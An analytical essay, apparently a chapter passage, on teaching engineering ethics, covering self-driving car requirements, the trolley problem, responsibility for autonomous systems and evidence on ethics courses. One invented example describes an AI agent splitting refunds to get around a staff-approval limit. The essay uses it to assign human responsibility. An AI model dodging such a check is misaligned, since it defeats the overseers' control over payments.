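Dodig-Crnkovic's Hamburg claim that only professionals know what is in the "black boxes" is hard to maintain for learning systems. Her own view that such systems don't simply do what people programmed also counts against it, because if they did, their designers could predict them much better.

The comparison between computers and minds needs the same qualification. An engineer can copy a neural network, inspect every number in it and run it again on the same input, none of which anyone can do with a human brain. But an engineer who can see all the numbers may still not understand why they produce a particular decision. Johnson already accepted in 2006 that computers can learn to behave in ways well beyond their programmers' comprehension.

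Professionals know other things that outsiders usually don't, such as which data they used, which tests they skipped and which cheaper part they chose. This knowledge makes them responsible for a good deal. It also helps with a possible loophole in the Miller committee's rule, which covers only foreseeable effects. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for harms that nobody foresaw. A designer who cannot foresee a particular accident may still foresee that the system will meet situations outside its tests. Johnson's point about risky behaviour applies to releasing it anyway.

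### Why the trolley problem is a poor guide to design

Public discussion of self-driving cars has often focused instead on whom the car should kill. In the usual version of the trolley problem, a car is going too fast to stop before it hits a group of people, but could swerve and kill one pedestrian. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, call this framing "grossly misleading". Such a dilemma is designed to have no good solution, whereas engineers can tell better solutions to their problems from worse ones.

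In *Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem*, Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic (2018) add technical objections. The thought experiment assumes that the car can determine who will live and who will die. They say the sensors of the time might compare two groups by the space they filled, not by the number of people in them, and could not count the passengers in another car. A realistic choice would be between hitting an object the car has identified correctly and one it has not. They would rather have researchers work on "how not to kill at all". For example, a car can calculate the free space around it and drive slowly enough to stop within that space.

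They also object that the problem gives different lives different values. Some versions have people choose by age, profession or social rank, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving has ruled out. A car that made such choices would also need access to everyone's personal records. This objection works against those versions, but not against the simple choice between five people and one, where the numbers matter because each life counts equally.

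Engineers who reject the trolley problem must still make some choices about who bears a risk. When a car passes a cyclist, moving further left protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. A programmer must decide how much space to leave without knowing what will happen. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that philosophers still disagree about whether comparing such cases to the trolley problem helps. The case against making the trolley problem the centre of attention is stronger, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* likewise argues that many other design choices matter far more morally.

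### A table of requirements

Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, present a table of ten technical and ten social requirements, each with challenges and approaches. They drew the list from guidelines and earlier research, then discussed it at seminars and science festivals, with four academic experts, and with one practitioner from a company involved in making self-driving vehicles. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, adapted it to robots in general and added an eleventh social requirement on the psychological effects of companion robots, because such a robot may deceive a vulnerable user or encourage emotional attachment.

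Three of the 21 rows, in shortened form, show how the table works:

| Requirement | Challenges | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Inadequate hardware or software; trade-offs with cost; intervening after a major failure | Put safety first; learn from use; specify a safe mode; prepare for loss of control |
| Privacy | Trade-offs with collecting, storing and sharing data | Follow laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
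| Responsibility and accountability | Assigning and distributing both | Include human values and ethical principles in the design process |

The safety row covers the choice of sensors. Laser radar was expensive but worked well in most weather, while cameras and ultrasonic sensors were cheaper but did worse in rain. Holstein and colleagues cite a study of pedestrian deaths which found that, depending on its sensors, a car could have detected the pedestrian adequately in anywhere from under 30% to over 90% of the cases. An engineer who recommends the cheaper sensor to reduce the car's price is therefore also making a decision about pedestrians' lives.

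Testing before launch can't settle whether a self-driving car is safe enough. In their 2018 paper, Holstein and colleagues cite an estimate that a car would need to cover about 11 billion miles to show that it fails less often than human drivers. The estimate assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. By 2019 the self-driving company Waymo had driven just over 10 million miles on roads, about a thousandth of that distance, plus 7 billion in simulation. Changing a single line of code might require the count to start again. Engineers must therefore decide how much evidence is enough, and they can't work that out from the principle "put safety first".

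Privacy conflicts with safety because a car that records more can often decide better. It may film pedestrians who never agreed to it, so someone has to decide what data to store, who can see it and when to delete it. Using phone signals to locate people would help the car avoid them, but might put anyone with a flat phone battery at a disadvantage. Under security in the same table, the authors want all data to remain accessible after an accident so that others can learn from it. That could conflict with deleting data early, and the advice to follow the GDPR leaves engineers with much to work out.

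The accountability row is the least helpful of the three. Holstein and colleagues define accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions, and they admit that distributing responsibility is still an open problem. They listed accountability among the technical requirements in 2018 and had moved it to the social ones by 2021. The move makes sense, since a flight recorder can preserve evidence, but people have to decide who must explain it. A team using the table would have to add a column naming the person who answers for each decision.

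### Three contexts and three rankings

Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues say a team should use the table in three contexts. The context of application covers where the robot works and what it can sense. Privacy matters least for a factory robot, more for a car, and most for a companion robot in someone's home. In the context of design, production and maintenance, engineers turn each requirement into concrete steps. The context of oversight includes the laws, guidelines and public scrutiny that should change as people learn from experience.

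The three authors also independently ranked the requirements for transport, social, industrial, medical, military and entertainment robots. Their rankings differed, which they attribute to each person's perspective and experience. They conclude that interdisciplinary teams should make these assessments, weighing several criteria together.

The result comes from only three people, who had written the list together. But if they disagreed, a manager, a nurse and a programmer are unlikely to agree. A larger team will bring more relevant knowledge but won't remove the disagreement, and averaging the scores could hide a serious objection raised by the only member who knows the patients. A sensible team would ask each member to rank the requirements before the discussion, record the reasons for large differences and say who makes the final decision. The paper's example of an interdisciplinary team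 is Waymo's safety board, which consists of executives from safety, engineering and product teams. It has no place for stakeholders outside the company, who should be involved according to the table.

Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues treat education as part of oversight, repeating a line from the chapter on cars that "ethics is ensured through education, constant information sharing and negotiation of priorities". In their table, they also recommend ethics training under legislation and standards. This training was for engineers in the car chapter, but the version for robots extends it to all "involved stakeholders", which would include managers and users.

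This gives education a different role from that of a university course, which students take once, perhaps years before the systems they will work on exist. Oversight that is revised after accidents needs people who keep learning, including the officials who write the rules. But "ensured" is too strong, because a well-trained engineer can still be overruled about the cost of a sensor. The paper does not specify who should provide the training or how often.

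### An illustration with an AI agent

The scheme can also be applied to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The following example is invented, and the analysis is not Dodig-Crnkovic's own. A shop uses an agent to clear a backlog of refunds, but staff must approve any payment above 100 euros. Approval is slow, so the agent splits larger refunds into several smaller payments.

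The agent's functional responsibility was to pay refunds within the limit. It failed, so engineers should correct it, and blaming it would achieve nothing. In the context of application, a manager decided to give it access to the payment system. In the context of design, its developers chose whether to test how it behaves when a rule blocks its task, and whoever built the payment system applied the limit to each payment instead of each customer. In the context of oversight, someone should have been reading the payment records. Nobody told the agent to split the payments, but its developers could have foreseen that a program set to clear a backlog quickly might well bypass a slow step.

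*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries. It also describes current agents as "severely lacking" in the capacity for moral decisions. The shop can transfer the authority to make payments, and it can set the boundaries more carefully next time. Transferring accountability to the agent would be a mistake, because the shop's customers and auditors need an explanation from someone who can be held to it. Before the agent starts work, the shop should name the person who will give that explanation and make sure that person can switch the agent off.

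## How to judge whether the teaching works

Dodig-Crnkovic argues that engineers need ethics teaching because of the decisions they make at work, so the best evidence that a course is effective would be that its students later make better decisions there. She gives other kinds of evidence, such as the good course evaluations, active discussions and student publications she reported in 2015.

In evaluations, students found the Mälardalen course useful and relevant to their future work. Dodig-Crnkovic gives no figures, so we can't tell how many students answered or how many disagreed. Students also usually fill in evaluations before they have had much chance to use what they learned. Industrial doctoral students are better placed to judge because they already work for companies. Active discussion shows that the format held students' attention, but they can enjoy an argument without learning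 much from it.

The written work is stronger evidence because other people can read it. Three industrial doctoral students, Kade among them, turned their course papers into thesis chapters. The other two wrote about the ethical consequences of software testing practices and about how ethical attitudes relate to the effectiveness of development teams. In the Paris slides, Dodig-Crnkovic also lists six papers from a 2017 doctoral symposium, all of which grew out of course essays, on topics ranging from cloud computing to predicting pregnancy complications in Uganda. Holstein wrote one of the six and later wrote the articles on self-driving cars with Dodig-Crnkovic.

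These papers show that some students can do ethical analysis well enough to publish it, but not what a typical student learned, because the slides list the successes without the number of students who took the courses. Dodig-Crnkovic also co-authored many other student papers on her list, so it is hard to know what those students could have done alone. The students who publish on ethics may also be the ones who cared about it before they enrolled.

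None of this measures how students later behave at work. An engineer could publish a careful paper on workplace privacy and still say nothing when an employer installs more cameras. Dodig-Crnkovic also did not compare her students with similar students who had not taken a course. Her claim that separate courses have a more lasting effect than single lectures would need such a comparison, with both groups tested some time after the teaching ended.

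### The European survey and Ethics4EU

Dodig-Crnkovic later co-authored a survey of other universities, *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes* (Stavrakakis, Gordon and colleagues, 2021). In early 2020, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 152 universities and received one response each from 61, in 23 countries. They asked whether each university taught computer ethics to computing students and, if so, who taught it, how, for how many hours and with what kind of assessment. They asked universities that didn't teach it why not.

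Of the 61 universities, 39 taught computer ethics. The type of university made a large difference, though the authors don't dwell on it. Of the 19 institutions that focus on technical subjects, 18 taught it, compared with only 21 of the 42 that teach all subjects. General universities have philosophers on staff, so perhaps their computing departments assume that someone else is dealing with ethics.

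Computer scientists taught ethics at 72% of the universities that offered it, people with a background in ethics at 44%, and philosophers at 31%. Many universities used more than one kind of teacher. Dodig-Crnkovic's view that computing people can teach the subject therefore matches common practice. But two thirds of these universities gave it ten hours or less per semester, far below the roughly 26 hours in the Mälardalen timetable, and only seven of the 39 gave it more than 20.

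Among the 22 universities without computer ethics, 73% of respondents blamed a lack of time, 73% a lack of available staff and 50% a lack of expertise. The survey's summary mentions only staff availability and expertise, as does the summary published by SEFI (2021), the European Society for Engineering Education. Leaving out time matters because a department can train or hire a teacher and still have no room in the degree for the subject. SEFI also writes that the "vast majority" of these institutions agreed the subject was important, but the survey's table shows that 14 of the 22 did.

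Universities chose whether to answer the survey, so those interested in ethics are probably overrepresented. The questionnaire was in English only, and one person answered for each university. Seven of the 22 universities that did not teach ethics were Italian, although Stavrakakis and colleagues found that leaving out one, two or three responses at a time did not change the overall trends. More importantly for judging a course, they did not measure learning. Some respondents claimed that teaching ethics wouldn't make students more ethical, and the survey can't show whether they were right.

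The survey was part of Ethics4EU, an EU-funded Erasmus+ project. Dympna O'Sullivan of TU Dublin led the project, with teams from France, Sweden and Italy and the association Informatics Europe. According to SEFI's *The dynamic world of digital ethics* (2020), the project started from the complaint that ethics is often taught as a standalone subject, with little technical context, by people from outside computing. The survey supports this only in part. A standalone module was the most common arrangement, at 38%, but the other 61% included at least some ethics in other modules, and most universities had computer scientists teach it.

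Ethics4EU set out to develop new curricula and teaching materials. Informatics Europe describes focus groups with academics, industry specialists and citizens, and guidelines to help computing teachers prepare their own classes. Mälardalen followed the project with the ethics course for computer science teachers that Dodig-Crnkovic mentioned in Hamburg. Such a course addresses the lack of expertise, but it can't create time in a crowded degree. To find out whether it works, one would have to check whether the teachers start teaching ethics, and then look at their students.

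Informatics Europe's ethics working group has since launched another survey to see how Covid-19, new AI tools and new laws have changed the situation.

### How many students have to take a course

For *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025), Weichert, Kim and colleagues read the published degree requirements of 250 computer science programmes in 33 countries, which avoided the problem of voluntary answers. Of these programmes, 33.2% required a standalone computing ethics course and 46.4% offered none. Fourteen of the 26 American universities in the world's top 100 for computer science offered no such course, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200.

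Weichert and colleagues report much lower figures than earlier surveys and suspect that self-selection inflated the earlier ones. But much of the gap with the European survey comes from definitions. Stavrakakis and colleagues counted ethics taught inside other modules, which Weichert and colleagues left out. If we count only European universities with at least some standalone teaching, the share falls from 64% to 46%. The comparable share for universities outside the United States in the newer study is 38%. This leaves a much smaller gap, though the two samples also differ in other ways.

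Their sample consists of highly ranked and research-intensive universities. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (2026) uses a random sample of American programmes instead, because earlier counts left out many small colleges.

Requiring an ethics course doesn't guarantee that it has an effect. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) studies how computing students in Canada and the United States look for jobs. Almost all the universities it checked required some ethics teaching, and 56% required a standalone course. Yet it concludes that curricula as a whole do not appear to teach students how to make ethical decisions about their careers, including whom to work for. The study had almost no untaught students for comparison, so it can't show what the students would have done without any ethics teaching.

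### Do trained engineers act differently?

The most encouraging evidence is a survey of over 500 employed engineers, which Goldenkoff and Cech carried out with Cynthia Finelli and describe in *Are tomorrow’s engineers ready to face AI’s ethical challenges?* Engineers with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely than the others to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have acted on one.

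The 30% and 52% figures are relative, so if 20 in every 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, 26 in every 100 trained engineers would have. Much of the difference in action may come from noticing, since people can act only on problems they have noticed. If both percentages are simple ratios of rates across all the engineers, trained engineers who noticed a problem were only about 17% more likely to act on it (1.52 divided by 1.30). Training would then be linked more closely to noticing problems than to acting on them.

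The survey shows a correlation. Students who already care about the public may choose ethics courses and later speak up at work, as they would have done without the course. Memory can produce the same pattern. An engineer who took a compulsory course 15 years ago and found it pointless may have forgotten it and answered "no", so the survey counts an indifferent person as untrained. An engineer who has just reported a safety problem is more likely to remember the lecture on whistleblowing.

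*Learning to prioritize the public good*, apparently the full analysis of this survey, uses a representative sample of American engineers and regression, which can adjust for differences the researchers measured but not for unmeasured ones, such as how conscientious the engineers already were. One result makes it more plausible that training has a real effect. Training in engineering classes was associated with noticing and acting, but training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college had comparatively little impact. If the association arose only because caring engineers sought out training and remembered it, one would expect a similar link for professional societies, which people usually join by choice. Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had such training.

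Goldenkoff and Cech report on a cohort study in which Cech followed 326 engineering students and found that their concern for ethics fell during their degrees and did not recover afterwards. Anyone who tests students only before and after a course could therefore misjudge it. If concern normally falls over a year, a course that keeps it level has helped, but this would be visible only with a comparison group.

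### What studies of courses usually measure

Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics in AI Engineering Education*, reviewed 25 studies of AI ethics teaching in higher education, published between 2021 and May 2025. One of them tested an Ethics4EU case study about the COMPAS risk-scoring software, which students worked through in a programming module. Twenty of the 25 reported positive results. Only five had a control group, and only three of the 88 sources of data were follow-up surveys.

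The positive results are also weaker than the count suggests. In one study, 84.6% of students said applying ethical theories through role-play was effective. In another, 85% agreed that they now better understood how to use generative AI ethically. These are students' opinions of their own learning, the same kind of evidence as Dodig-Crnkovic's course evaluations, though expressed in numbers. Some of the other successes have little to do with ethics, such as the finding that automated essay scores agreed well with those of human markers.

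The review also found larger gains from whole courses than from single sessions, as Dodig-Crnkovic would expect. But the studies had different students, topics and tests, so the comparison is weak.

Cech and Finelli (2025) come closer to measuring what matters in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*. They taught a course to 16 students at the University of Michigan for two hours a week over seven weeks. The students learned to recognise threats to the public, then practised responses such as writing a newspaper opinion piece and planning how to blow the whistle. On the first and last day, they answered the same questions, drawn from the earlier research on employed engineers. After the course, they worried significantly more about what technology does to privacy and security. Most of the other changes were in the hoped-for direction, but with so few students they could easily be due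 to chance.

The course was an elective. Cech and Finelli suggest that its students were unusually committed from the start and so had less room to improve, which would mean the results understate the course's effect. But committed students could just as well be the easiest to influence.

Teachers can use a ready-made questionnaire, the RAISE scale, to measure attitudes toward responsible AI. Mirsch, Knoth and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering*, using answers from 235 engineering students and professionals in Germany. Respondents rate their agreement with 15 statements from 1 to 5. Seven statements concern avoiding harm, three transparency and five privacy. One is about whether the engineer would order external audits of AI systems in work that affects the public.

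The researchers planned separate scales for fairness, responsibility and avoiding harm, but merged them because the answers overlapped so much. They also dropped weak items and then checked the final version on the same 235 people, so it needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

The scale has two drawbacks as a test of a course. Average scores were already between 3.9 and 4.1, which leaves little room for improvement. The scale also relies on what people say about themselves. Mirsch and colleagues excluded 38 respondents whose other answers seemed implausibly virtuous, but students who have just spent a week on ethics know which answer their teacher hopes for.

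### A workable evaluation

Many doctoral students have to take a course like the one at Chalmers, but they don't all have to take it at once, which makes a better evaluation possible. The university could recruit students who can wait a year without delaying their degrees, then draw lots to decide which half takes the course now and which half takes it a year later. Every student would still get the course, and enthusiasm wouldn't affect who is in which group. Both groups would complete the same measurements at the same times.

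| What to measure | Before | Just after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of an unfamiliar case | First case | Second case | Third case |
| Attitudes, by questionnaire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethical issues noticed and raised at work | In the past year | No | In the past year |
| Changes to the student's own project | Current plans | Intended changes | Changes made or formally proposed |

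For the case analysis, students read two pages about a project outside their field. They write down who could be harmed, what they would do and the best objection to it. Two markers score the answers without knowing which group each student is in. Students get the cases in different orders so that one easy case doesn't distort the result.

The last row of the table is the most important, because it concerns conduct. A change might be a data field the student stopped collecting, a new consent form or an application for ethical review. Students should supply a dated document, since people easily misremember what they meant to do as what they did. Formal proposals count too, because a supervisor may reject one even when the student has done everything right. Someone other than the teacher should collect all this and keep it confidential, or students will leave out whatever embarrasses their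 supervisors.

When students report more problems, they may have learned to see ones that were there all along, so the increase is not a bad sign.

The evaluators should decide in advance which result would count against the course. A sensible choice is a finding that, after a year, students who took it are no more likely than those still waiting to take it to have made or proposed a documented change. High ratings from students shouldn't outweigh that result. If the students analyse cases better but act no differently, the organisers should claim only that the course teaches analysis. If their advantage on the cases disappears within the year, the organisers shouldn't claim a lasting effect. A rise in the questionnaire scores alone would suggest that the students have learned what to say.

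A finding of no effect is informative only if enough students take part. Suppose that a fifth of the waiting students would change their projects anyway, and the organisers hope the course will raise this to two fifths. They would need about 80 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a fifth of each group changed their projects, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so the result would rule out the hoped-for gain of 20 points but not a gain of 10.

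A compulsory course could recruit that many students over several rounds. A class of 14, as on the Mälardalen timetable, is too small for this, but its teacher could still use the blind-marked cases, write to former students after a year, and pool the results with colleagues at other universities.
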